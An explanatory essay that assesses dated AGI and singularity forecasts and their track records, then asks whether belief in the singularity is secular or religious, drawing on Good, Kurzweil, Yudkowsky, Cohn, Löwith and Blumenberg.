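Most recent forecasts are about AGI or superintelligence and do not mention the singularity. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis narrowed his forecast to two to three years during 2026. The news site Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, his co-founder at Google DeepMind, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Legg means a system that can do the ordinary range of human mental tasks, which is far less than Good required. In 2011 he wrote that he expected human-level AI around 2028, so his date has hardly changed in fifteen years.

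Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but has to supply a version precise enough to be proved false, and considers that version unlikely to come true. The most detailed dated forecast is *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027.

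| Forecaster | Claim | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | More probable than not: an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century | The machine did not appear |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | The thirty years ran out in 2023; the wider window is open |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | Met in short tests; the bet runs to 2029 |
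| Kurzweil, 2005 | The Singularity in 2045 | Open, with no agreed test |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 50% chance by 2047 of machines better and cheaper at every task | Open; a year earlier the answer was 2060 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | 2027 the most likely year for AGI | Open; since moved later, then earlier, and made conditional |
| Anthropic, 2025 | "Powerful AI" by early 2027 | Open for a few more months |
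| Hassabis, 2026 | AGI within two to three years | Open until some time in 2029 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Over 50% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028 | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Median of 2040 for full automation | Open |

Good called the machine only "more probable than not", so its absence does not by itself prove him wrong. A weather forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain is not necessarily wrong if the day stays dry. The same is true of most modern forecasts. Erdil gives an 80% chance that no expert-beating AI will arrive by the start of 2029, and Kokotajlo gives at most 50%. If none arrives, the result will favour Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6, which is weak evidence that he is the better forecaster. Intermediate predictions can show sooner which of them is more accurate. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots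 that fold laundry at roughly human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence.

Two attempts to score recent forecasts give opposite impressions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had expected too little progress over eighteen months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest off, while AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

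The ledger scores the most prominent public claims against their deadlines, while Todd compares predicted with actual progress across several groups. Todd says that what company leaders promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. A six-month promise kept after twelve months is a miss in the ledger but a fairly good forecast by Todd's measure. Todd's measure is more useful for deciding whether to prepare, and the ledger's is more useful for deciding whether to trust an exact date.

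### Who graded Kurzweil?

Kurzweil marked his own predictions in 2010. Of 147, he judged 115 entirely correct and another 12 essentially correct, which makes 86%.

Outside volunteers gave lower marks when Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked them to grade 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Their grades split roughly evenly between right and wrong. Armstrong found many of the volunteers through LessWrong, whose readers take the singularity more seriously than most people do, so hostility probably doesn't explain the lower marks. When he later repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019, new volunteers judged more than half of them plainly wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) also includes the 1999 book's predictions among its five case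 studies.

Getting half of one's ten-year predictions right is respectable, and Armstrong thought so too. But the gap between 86% and about 50% exists mostly because different people decided what counted as correct. Kurzweil's record on gadgets is also weak evidence for his prediction about 2045. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence was in 2005, and nobody has a unit of intelligence for checking that.

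### Just in time to be saved

Critics have long suspected that people set the date of the singularity so that they will live to see it. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that a wonderful technology will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetime. Maes had looked up everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading, and compared their dates with the years they would turn seventy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks told Kelly that the years matched in every case. Nobody kept the data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

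Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the law on predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation sympathetic to the idea, had collected 257 predictions from literature published since 1950, of which 95 gave a date. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone gave a range. For 55 predictions, he and Sotala could also estimate when the predictor would die.

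If the law held, the predicted years would cluster around the year each predictor was expected to die. Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of that date, before or after. Chance would produce about the same share, since a ten-year band would contain a fifth of the gaps if they were spread evenly over fifty years.

AI Impacts ran a different check on a later version of the same collection. Under the law, a thirty-year-old should predict AI in about fifty years and a seventy-year-old in about ten, so age and predicted waiting time should be strongly negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

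Both tests concern human-level AI, which would not by itself save anybody from death. AI Impacts suggests that the law might still hold for uploading or the singularity, where the personal stakes are higher. That is possible, but the only evidence is Maes's lost survey and a small search by Kelly, which mostly found that many people expect AI within their lifetimes. Kurzweil's date of 2045 does not fit the law especially well, since he was born in 1948 and would be 97. Hope of rescue also cannot easily explain why some people who dread the event predict early dates. AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect AI to turn out well also expect it sooner, which would test for wishful thinking more directly.

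Armstrong and Sotala did find a different bias. About a third of the predictions, 34 of the 95, put AI 16 to 25 years away. That is near enough to make the predictor's work seem important, but far enough away that a wrong prediction won't embarrass them soon. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Other writers often repeat this finding, but it rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one recording whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictors properly, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers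 fell 10 to 25 years ahead, against 27% for other AI researchers. The data were very sparse, but they suggest that people who choose to work on AGI are more optimistic about it than their colleagues.

The 2012 paper's best reason for distrusting predicted dates is unaffected by the error. People become good at predicting when they get quick feedback, and nobody had ever seen a human-level AI arrive. Armstrong and Sotala added that it is easier to predict when steady work will be finished than when someone will have an insight, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as a problem whose solution nobody could date. VentureBeat reports that AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of it in November 2026. Forecasters now get far more feedback than they did in 2012, at least about tasks that a computer can check.

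### When a date passes

People who call the singularity a prophecy often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists had infiltrated a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would collect the faithful the day before.

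No saucer came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, the believers, who had previously avoided publicity, now rushed to tell the newspapers. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that people who have committed themselves heavily to a belief, and are among others who share it, may respond to its failure by recruiting more believers. The case helped launch the theory of cognitive dissonance, which concerns the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

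In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used newly unsealed archives to argue that most of this is false. The group had been recruiting for months beforehand. One leading member, the physician Charles Laughead, had issued two press releases and lost his university post for pressing his beliefs on patients. Afterwards Martin recanted and the group broke up. The psychologists also interfered heavily. Riecken pretended to have special spiritual standing, and he conceded afterwards that his own behaviour had "precipitated" the group's most dramatic moments.

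Other studies had already failed to find the effect. Researchers who followed a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group through failed apocalypses did not see a surge of conviction, and two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found less recruiting after a missed date. The Witnesses did survive several missed dates, however. The scholar of religion J. Gordon Melton used cases of survival to argue, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), that failed predictions tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly replies that scholars mostly study the groups that survived. He says that two of Melton's five groups fell apart at once, one lost many members and the fate of another can't be verified.

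It is harder to show that the psychologists knew their account was false, as Kelly alleges, than to show that it was false. Even without that accusation, the book is no longer good evidence that believers in the singularity would redouble their efforts after a missed date. The comparison was always loose, since Martin predicted one rescue on one day, while the forecasters in the table disagree by decades. Belief in the singularity has also already outlasted Good's century and the "Doomsday" date, mostly because few people had committed themselves to either.

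### Honest updating and rescue

A forecaster can move a date later without trying to rescue a belief. Suppose somebody thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The median is then between six and seven years away. After a year without superintelligence, the median is still between six and seven years away, so the predicted date has moved a year later even though the forecaster has been consistent. But the chance of meeting the original deadline has to fall. The chance of superintelligence within seven years is 52% at the start, and after one uneventful year, with six left, it is 47%. Someone rescuing the belief gives a new date with the old confidence and drops the old date without comment.

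Kokotajlo's predicted date for AGI receded for a while. In December 2022 his median was 2027, and in January 2026 it was December 2030, so after three years the predicted date was no closer. Newspapers made the delay look larger by comparing the group's most likely year, 2027, with its later medians. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. For example, a forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 a 15% chance and the next two years 10% each has 2027 as the most likely year and 2030 as the median.

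He did give reasons, though. He pointed to an argument about the gap between benchmark scores and useful work, and to events running slower than his scenario. Because the scenario contained numbers, anyone could check whether events were running slower. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but they considered that a worse measure and led with the lower figure. With later data, they raised their estimate to about 75%.

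The forecasts then moved earlier. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) made Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone more than a year earlier. The milestone is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off its human programmers than give up AI for programming. One reason for the change was that the time horizons METR measures were doubling faster than he had assumed. He had also thought the milestone required AI to manage three-year tasks 80% of the time, but he cut this to one-year tasks because a new model impressed him. Lowering the requirement brings the date closer without any further progress in AI, and outsiders cannot check whether the model justified it.

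The largest move came in November, after METR reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They now think AI will likely replace human AI researchers during 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that it will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They published the size of their error and looked for its cause, but admitted that they had not clearly found one.

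Such an update is honest, but it can still be too large. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People who predict later dates often accept that AI research will be automated but doubt that AI will then master other fields, because it may lack the data. METR did not study that second step. Mowshowitz thinks the new forecasts point in the right direction, but he puts the chance that AI replaces AI researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He adds that anyone shocked by the report should have changed their forecast months earlier.

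Musk's dates look more like an attempt to rescue the belief. After his predicted date of 2025 passed, he moved it to 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 he announced that superintelligence had arrived, although the best models were still failing Epoch AI's office tasks. If he had said in advance which tasks a superintelligence must do, he could not have announced its arrival so easily.

Kokotajlo's group has also changed the meaning of its forecasts, though openly. In August the AI Futures Project announced that its dates would from then on assume development as fast as is technically feasible. The November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the same post calls for a pause. If governments impose one, the prediction for 2027 will be neither right nor wrong. A complete pause would be easy to recognise, but if companies only test their models for longer before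 using them in research, critics could dispute whether that slowdown excuses a missed date. The group could prevent this argument by stating now how many months of delay would count as a slowdown.

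## In what sense is the belief secular or religious?

The predicted date of the singularity does not show whether belief in it is secular. A Christian and an atheist could both accept Kokotajlo's forecast for 2027 and prepare for it in the same way, while disagreeing about whether God had arranged it. Asking believers whether their belief is secular does not settle the question either, because a belief can be secular in one sense of the word and not in another.

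### Three meanings of "secular"

An event is secular in one sense if it has natural causes, as an earthquake does. A belief is secular in another sense if it involves no supernatural agent, such as a god. These usually go together, but a Christian can believe that an earthquake had entirely natural causes and that God designed the laws behind them. Someone who thinks history must end well because justice requires it is appealing to neither a supernatural agent nor a natural cause.

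A belief can also be called secular or religious because of what it does for the people who hold it. Religions commonly offer people consolation about death, a community and a view of what matters most. An atheist's belief may offer all of these, in which case it is not secular in this sense, no matter what kind of causes it involves.

Some definitions of religion go by content and require gods or the supernatural, which fits badly with forms of Buddhism in which gods hardly matter. Others go by function, as when the theologian Paul Tillich described faith as "ultimate concern". Definitions of this kind can count nationalism, or some people's devotion to football, as religious.

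Lincoln Cannon is a Mormon and a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. Transhumanism is the movement that wants people to use technology to exceed the ordinary limits of body and mind. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) complained that most dictionaries define religion by the supernatural and so exclude him, although he considers himself religious. Mormons traditionally believe that God has a body and works within natural law. Cannon preferred a dictionary that referred to the superhuman and to pursuits of supreme importance. The difference matters here because a superintelligence is superhuman by definition but need not be supernatural.

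### The case for calling it secular

The secular case rests on Yudkowsky's Principle of Ultratechnology, the part of his 2000 document that attributes the singularity to people and technology rather than to destiny. He concluded that greater-than-human intelligence had to involve better hardware, such as an AI or a brain implant, and that a new personal philosophy would not count, however brilliant. This rules out enlightenment through meditation. He did not object to magic in principle, and said he would perform a ritual for creating an AI "in a flash" if he were convinced he had found one, but judging from history, he thought magic would not work.

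When he denied that the singularity is destined, he rejected only the idea that it must come for moral reasons. Elsewhere in the document he came close to calling superintelligence inevitable, writing that if humanity survives the next thousand years, someone will sooner or later start enhancing brains or build an AI, no matter what safeguards are in place. But his reason was that people tinker, which is an ordinary cause and doesn't require a belief in fate.

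He also let religious people join. A Singularitarian could have a religious purpose as long as it did not affect "the engineering details", and ideally would mention it at most once. The principle was partly meant to protect the word's reputation, because he expected "a lot of loonies" to take it up once the idea became public.

"Secular" is a later paraphrase of "natural" and "non-mystical", and does not appear in the document. It can suggest more than Yudkowsky claimed, because the principle covers causes, not what the belief does for believers. He wrote that working on the singularity freed him from the background guilt of living in a rich civilisation, and he wished unhappy people could know that someone was trying to end their suffering. A reader could accept everything he says about causes and still think this resembles religious consolation.

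*Transhumanist Religious Experience* (Horváth and Lovász, 2026) discusses the philosopher Boris Rähme's view that religion involves a commitment either to supernatural entities or to "impersonal processes possessed of moral purpose". Rähme concludes that transhumanism is mostly an ideology rather than a religion, because most of its literature lacks supernatural themes. But Kurzweil's version of the singularity may be an exception. His law of accelerating returns describes an impersonal process, and he calls the spread of intelligence through all matter the "ultimate destiny" of the universe. He may only be forecasting that intelligence will spread, but if he means that the universe exists for this purpose, his belief is religious by Rähme's definition, even though it involves no god.

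### The case for calling it religious

The best-known name for the religious reading, "Apocalyptic AI", comes from Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2010) applies the term to popular science books by Kurzweil, the roboticist Hans Moravec and a few others, and compares them with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. The ancient writers thought that good people were suffering in a corrupt world, that God would soon defeat evil and found a new kingdom, and that the saved would live there in glorified bodies. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the trouble is the human body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies after a few decades. They expect evolution to overcome it soon, and uploaded minds to live on in machines and in cyberspace. They think even the dead may return, because a powerful enough computer could simulate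 them.

The parallel with religion is detailed, and writers who expect the singularity draw some of it themselves. Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion. Yet almost none of these writers believes in the God of the Bible, so their belief is not religious if religion requires a god. Geraci relies instead on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. This definition is so broad that a philosophy seminar comparing people with chimpanzees and imaginary Martians would come close to meeting it.

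Geraci also claims that Western writers have these hopes because Jewish and Christian apocalyptic ideas pervade their culture. He contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in manufactured things as well as in trees and rivers. Priests there sometimes performed rites when factories installed their first industrial robots, and Geraci connects this tradition with the welcome robots receive in public life. The comparison is suggestive, but Japan differs from the United States in much besides religion. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds, and an explanation that works only in hindsight is hard to test. His explanation also covers only some believers, since people can accept Good's argument for an intelligence explosion without wanting to leave their bodies.

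The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner takes the Rapture comparison literally in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012), which sets Kurzweil beside Hal Lindsey, whose bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) taught millions of Americans to expect the Rapture. Both men predict that the whole cosmos will change, starting within a generation and passing through stages they can already list. Lindsey's sequence begins with the Rapture, followed by seven years of tribulation, Christ's return, a thousand years of peace and a last rebellion, after which Christ takes the atoms of the galaxy apart and puts them back together. Kurzweil describes six epochs of evolution, in which people merge with their machines in the fifth and intelligence fills the universe in the sixth. Both timelines also span about forty years. Lindsey counted his from the founding of Israel in 1948, and Kurzweil's book appeared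 forty years before 2045, his date for the singularity.

Cole-Turner nevertheless calls Lindsey's and Kurzweil's views "profoundly different in important ways". In Lindsey's story, technology makes things worse and God puts them right, whereas in Kurzweil's, salvation comes through technology. Lindsey's God exists from the beginning, while the nearest thing to a god in Kurzweil's account is a product of evolution that arrives at the end.

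Another difference undermines the joke about the Rapture more directly, because the Rapture saves only believers. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism*, points out that Christian and Jewish salvation depends on God's judgement of how people have lived, while the singularity's prophets offer immortality to every living person. The closest Christian parallel he finds is from 1803, when American Universalists declared that God would finally restore the whole human family. Kurzweil grew up a Unitarian, but Krüger warns against making much of this, because writers from other backgrounds reached the same conclusion. Moravec comes closer to leaving people behind, since he thought that beings who failed to keep up with their neighbours would probably be eaten for their materials, and that this might happen to humans who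 stayed on earth too long. But survival would depend on moving fast rather than on faith or virtue.

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, distinguishes several types of millennial belief in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008). Some come from a long disagreement among Christian theologians about the thousand years of peace foretold in Revelation. Premillennialists think Christ will return before the thousand years, after disasters that people cannot prevent. Postmillennialists think people must build the better world before Christ returns. Amillennialists do not expect a literal thousand years. Hughes also separates hopeful from fearful versions, and those with a saviour from those without. He thinks each type brings its own bias, such as underestimating dangers or assuming that nothing can be done about them.

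This typology is more useful than the Rapture joke because it sorts believers by what they think people can do. Kurzweil says that wars and depressions have not disturbed his curves, which could encourage his readers to sit back and wait. Yudkowsky insists that the singularity will happen only if people make it happen, which is closer to postmillennialism. Hughes himself classed Yudkowsky's institute as messianic, because a small, almost monastic group hoped to build a friendly machine that would protect everyone from the unfriendly ones, and he called this magical thinking. The charge of magical thinking needs a separate argument, because a plan to build a protective machine is magical only if the builders have no workable idea of how to do it, and an engineer can judge that better than a sociologist.

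### Cohn's five features

The historian Norman Cohn, who studied medieval movements that expected the end of the world, gave the most widely used test for this kind of belief. The article *Norman Cohn* in the *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements* explains that he came to use "millenarism" for belief in a salvation that is collective, terrestrial, imminent, total and miraculous. Kurzweil's, Vinge's and Yudkowsky's accounts of the singularity each meet some of these conditions.

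| Cohn's feature | Kurzweil | Vinge | Yudkowsky in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective: the faithful enjoy it as a group | Open to everyone, believer or not | Affects everyone but may save nobody | Affects everyone alike, whatever they believe |
| Terrestrial: on this earth, not in heaven | Starts on earth, then fills the universe | Starts on earth | Starts on earth |
| Imminent: soon and sudden | Soon but gradual | Soon and perhaps sudden | Soon and perhaps over in milliseconds |
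| Total: perfection, beyond mere improvement | Very nearly | Total change, possibly extinction | Perfection is possible but not certain |
| Miraculous: with supernatural help | No | No | No |

*Collective.* Cohn had in mind a reward for the faithful, but none of the three men limits the benefits to believers. Kurzweil is also concerned with his own survival, because a person has to live long enough to benefit. According to Krüger, Kurzweil takes 150 vitamin pills a day for this reason. He also hopes that computers will bring back the dead, so people who die too early might still benefit.

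*Terrestrial.* Kurzweil's uploaded minds would live in virtual worlds that run on physical computers, so they would not be in another world in Cohn's sense. But life without a biological body, in any landscape one likes, is close to what many people picture as heaven. The difference would not matter to some scholars. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021) reports that Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religions, counts heavenly as well as earthly salvation as millenarian.

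*Imminent.* Yudkowsky's document gives no year, but he wrote that his four grandparents were all alive and that he would like them to live until the singularity. Vinge thought the old rules might disappear "in the blink of an eye", which recalls St Paul's promise that the dead will rise "in the twinkling of an eye". Kurzweil's smooth curves meet only half of this condition, since they predict a change that is soon but not sudden.

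Cohn's medieval prophets promised total salvation, meaning perfection. Kurzweil comes close to promising this but qualifies the claim. He says that people will live as long as they want, and adds that this is subtly different from living forever. Yudkowsky hoped for more than Kurzweil did, but wrote that "it's not a promise" and "can never be a promise."

The *miraculous* condition separates the three men from Cohn's medieval subjects more than any other. In one version of his definition, Cohn required agents that are "consciously regarded as supernatural", and the three men regard a superintelligence as a machine. A critic could answer that a superintelligence is a god in all but name, and that a medieval peasant would have taken one for a god, but this version of the definition depends on what the believers themselves think.

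Cohn's conditions describe a kind of salvation, so counting how many each man meets would be misleading. A warning in 1962 that nuclear war was about to break out also described something collective, terrestrial, imminent and nearly total, but nobody would call it millenarian. The same applies to Vinge, because an event that might kill everyone is not salvation. Kurzweil predicts salvation and Yudkowsky hoped for it, and both are close to Cohn's type except that neither expects a miracle.

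Scholars differ on how much the miracle matters. Wessinger's definition includes secular cases. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, another article in CDAMM's dictionary, calls technological millenarianism "a secular framing" in which new technology brings about the perfected world that Christians expect from Jesus. In this usage, a belief can be both secular and millenarian. Cohn himself saw the old fantasies in Nazism and Stalinism, beneath what he considered a pseudo-scientific surface.

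Cohn was most troubled by the urge in all these movements to purify the world by destroying a group of people whom the believers thought evil. Nothing in Kurzweil, Vinge or Yudkowsky corresponds to this. He explained the urge through psychoanalysis. Some historians objected from the start, and Cohn himself later decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena, so anyone who uses his five features today should probably leave out his diagnosis of the believers.

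### Is progress a Christian idea?

Geraci's claim about origins belongs to an older argument over the idea of progress. In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that modern philosophies of history are Christian hope without God. He said that ancient Greek thinkers generally saw history as a cycle, while Jews and Christians expected a final fulfilment that would give meaning to everything before it. Condorcet, Comte and Marx gave up divine providence but still expected history to move toward a goal. Löwith thought this left them in a weak position, because that expectation had depended on the faith they gave up.

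Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that the two ideas have different structures. The Christian end breaks into history from outside, while progress extends something already going on. He also thought that belief in progress had its own sources. Astronomers had learned that some problems needed observations made over many generations, and seventeenth-century writers had argued that modern authors could equal the ancients. The early Church had prayed for the end of the world to be delayed, which makes it an unlikely source of optimism about the future.

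Blumenberg accepted some connection between Christianity and the modern idea of progress. He argued that Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole was for. When its answer lost authority, people kept asking the question, and modern thinkers extended a modest, non-Christian idea of progress to answer it. He called this "reoccupation".

Krüger's history of the singularity contains evidence for both philosophers. Löwith finds support in the work of the scholar of religion Ernst Benz, who showed that Christians had long expected history to speed up as the end approached. Columbus, who was convinced that the end was near, saw the lands he reached as Satan's last empire, which had to be converted before then. The French writer Fontenelle's argument for progress supports Blumenberg because it needs no theology. Fontenelle thought progress was assured because each generation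 can use its predecessors' knowledge and learn from their mistakes. His reasoning resembles Kurzweil's later law of accelerating returns.

In *The politics of transhumanism and the techno‐millennial imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), Hughes takes a position closer to Löwith's, but without the reproach. He argues that the wish to transform human life and the human body is ancient and found in many cultures, and that the Enlightenment redirected it from religion and magic into science. If the wish is that widespread, Christianity is only one of its forms, and finding the wish in Silicon Valley does not show that it came from the Bible.

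Blumenberg and Löwith can each explain a different part of the singularity. Good's intelligence explosion fits Blumenberg's account, since it starts from a fact about machine design and assumes nothing about the purpose of history. Vinge's version is harder to place because it ends in a break as complete as any in Revelation, but ordinary engineering produces that break from within history. The best evidence for Löwith is Kurzweil's sixth epoch, where the borrowing can be traced. According to Krüger, Kurzweil took the idea that intelligence will colonise the whole universe, and so realise God, from the physicist Frank Tipler. Tipler identifies the final state of the universe with God and calls it the "Omega Point", a name taken from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Even here, Blumenberg could say that Kurzweil has stretched a trend in computer hardware to answer a question about the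 meaning of the universe.

### What the believers are like

Most of this debate is about books, and a book can be full of religious imagery without having a religious effect on its readers. Geraci surveyed robotics hobbyists and found that 30% had read at least one Apocalyptic AI book, but that doesn't show how many believed what they read. At Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before his visit.

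The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007. More than nine in ten expected human progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention. About two-thirds called themselves atheists, agnostics or something similar, while a third reported some kind of religion or spirituality, including 8% who were Christian and 4% who were Buddhist. Most members therefore held secular views about what causes progress, but these answers don't establish whether transhumanism consoled anyone. Many of the members also did not expect a singularity by mid-century.

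More recent research is largely ethnographic, describing a small number of people closely without showing how typical they are. For *On Not Dying* (2020), the anthropologist Abou Farman spent time with Americans who hope that technology will let them live indefinitely, including some who were preparing for the singularity. He traces their hopes to tensions within the secular view itself, rather than to religious ideas disguised as science. In that view, a person is purely physical, so death is both a complete loss and, at least in principle, a technical problem. If Farman is right, the desire for immortality does not by itself show that a belief is religious, because a consistent materialist also has reasons to want it.

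The anthropologist Beth Singler found both hope and despair in her fieldwork among transhumanists and people preoccupied with superintelligence. She regards the singularity as an object of belief in its own right. One of her examples is Roko's basilisk, named after a LessWrong user who suggested in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to build it. Some readers reported distress, and Yudkowsky deleted the post. Singler compares the basilisk to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should bet on God's existence because the stakes are infinite. The basilisk involves nothing supernatural, and its inventor reached it through decision theory, yet it frightened a few people much as hell frightens believers. Most people who heard of it were not frightened, so it does not show how the belief usually affects people.

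Some scholars go further and see an emerging organised religion. According to Horváth and Lovász, Amarnath Amarasingam classed futurology as a new religious movement in 2008 because it had charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a vision of salvation. Kurzweil fits the role of leader fairly well, and Krüger compares *Transcendent Man*, an admiring documentary about him, to a legend of the saints. But Amarasingam's definition also requires such a movement to be small and separate from the mainstream, which fits the Extropians' mailing list of the 1990s better than the AI executives of 2026.

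Horváth and Lovász think both sides have neglected what transhumanists feel. They propose using the psychologist William James's marks of mystical experience. Such an experience is hard to put into words, seems to reveal a deep truth, is brief, and comes over a person without effort. Their main example comes from *Machines for Making Gods* (2022), Jon Bialecki's ethnography of the Mormon Transhumanist Association. A woman recalls lying connected to hospital machines during complications in childbirth and feeling gratitude and even fondness for them, because they had given life to her and her son.

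Horváth and Lovász seem generous in finding all of James's marks in this story. The woman was passive and the experience ended, but she describes it clearly and does not report learning any hidden truth. An atheist could feel the same gratitude. She also already had a religion, so her story cannot show that transhumanism supplies one to people who lack it.

Her association is the clearest case of people who hold both beliefs at once. Mormons have traditionally taught that human beings can become like God. In a 2006 document, the association set out parallels between the coming millennium and the singularity, and suggested that people might be meant to use technology to resurrect one another. On this view, the event has natural causes and human beings bring it about, which is enough to satisfy Yudkowsky's principle, but it also fulfils a prophecy.

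*The Compatibility of Religion and Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2012) argues that most world religions can accommodate the wish to transform human beings if their followers are willing to read scripture less literally. A premillennialist like Lindsey is not willing to do this, and he could not treat a computer company as the means of Christ's return without giving up most of what he expects.

Cannon says that the singularity is compatible with religion but is not itself one, although his years leading the association would seem to make him an ideal example for anyone who thinks it is. He rejects blind faith in a good outcome and favours trust combined with work to reduce the risks. He also says that, depending on the definition, he may not be a Singularitarian.

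## Does resemblance to religion make the forecast less credible?

Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045 could be correct even if the singularity gives its believers much of what heaven gives Christians. Critics who compare the two beliefs usually offer the similarity as a reason to doubt the forecast.

### Horgan's argument

In *The consciousness conundrum* (2008), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He wrote that he "would love to believe" in it, but most of the article explains why he did not. Neuroscientists had no theory of how a brain makes a mind, and the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman told him that the enthusiasts vastly underestimated the brain's complexity. Horgan found the yearning for the singularity understandable, but wanted scientists and engineers to work on problems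 such as poverty and climate change instead.

The Dish's blog post *The Singularity* (2008) quoted this closing passage as Horgan's "bottom line" and left out the neuroscience. Without it, the argument is that the singularity probably won't happen because its believers want what religious people want, such as escape from death, and beliefs that satisfy such wants are usually false.

Horgan states the first premise and leaves readers to supply the second, which a devout reader would reject. The best support for the second premise is that people have predicted a total transformation of human life many times, and it has never happened. That is a fair reason to start with a low probability. But most of those predictions rested on revelation, and one could equally well group the singularity with engineers' forecasts of aircraft and atomic power, which came true. Either record gives only a starting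 probability, which evidence about machines can then change.

The neuroscience has to be judged separately from the resemblance to religion. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, an updated version published in Scientific American eight years later, Horgan argued that nobody can upload a mind without knowing the neural code, the rules by which the brain turns electrical pulses into perceptions and memories. The neurobiologist Steven Rose imagined a device that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus. It still could not show what he was feeling, because that depends on his whole history, including nearly being run over by a bus as a child.

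This is a serious obstacle to uploading, but not to a machine that thinks in its own way. Yudkowsky told Horgan in the Scientific American interview that he did not expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, just as the first airplanes did not look like birds. Horgan's 2008 article did include some evidence about machines. In it, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, admitted that computers could not tell cats from dogs unless someone painstakingly programmed them to. By the mid-2010s, programs had learned to do it from examples, and Horgan's update does not include the remark.

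### Replies from Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

In *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), Kurzweil calls the comparison with religion "incorrect" because religions are "based on faith and not science". In Edge's *THE SINGULARITY*, he says his forecasts began with an interest in technology trends, which he projected forward and later refined into mathematical models.

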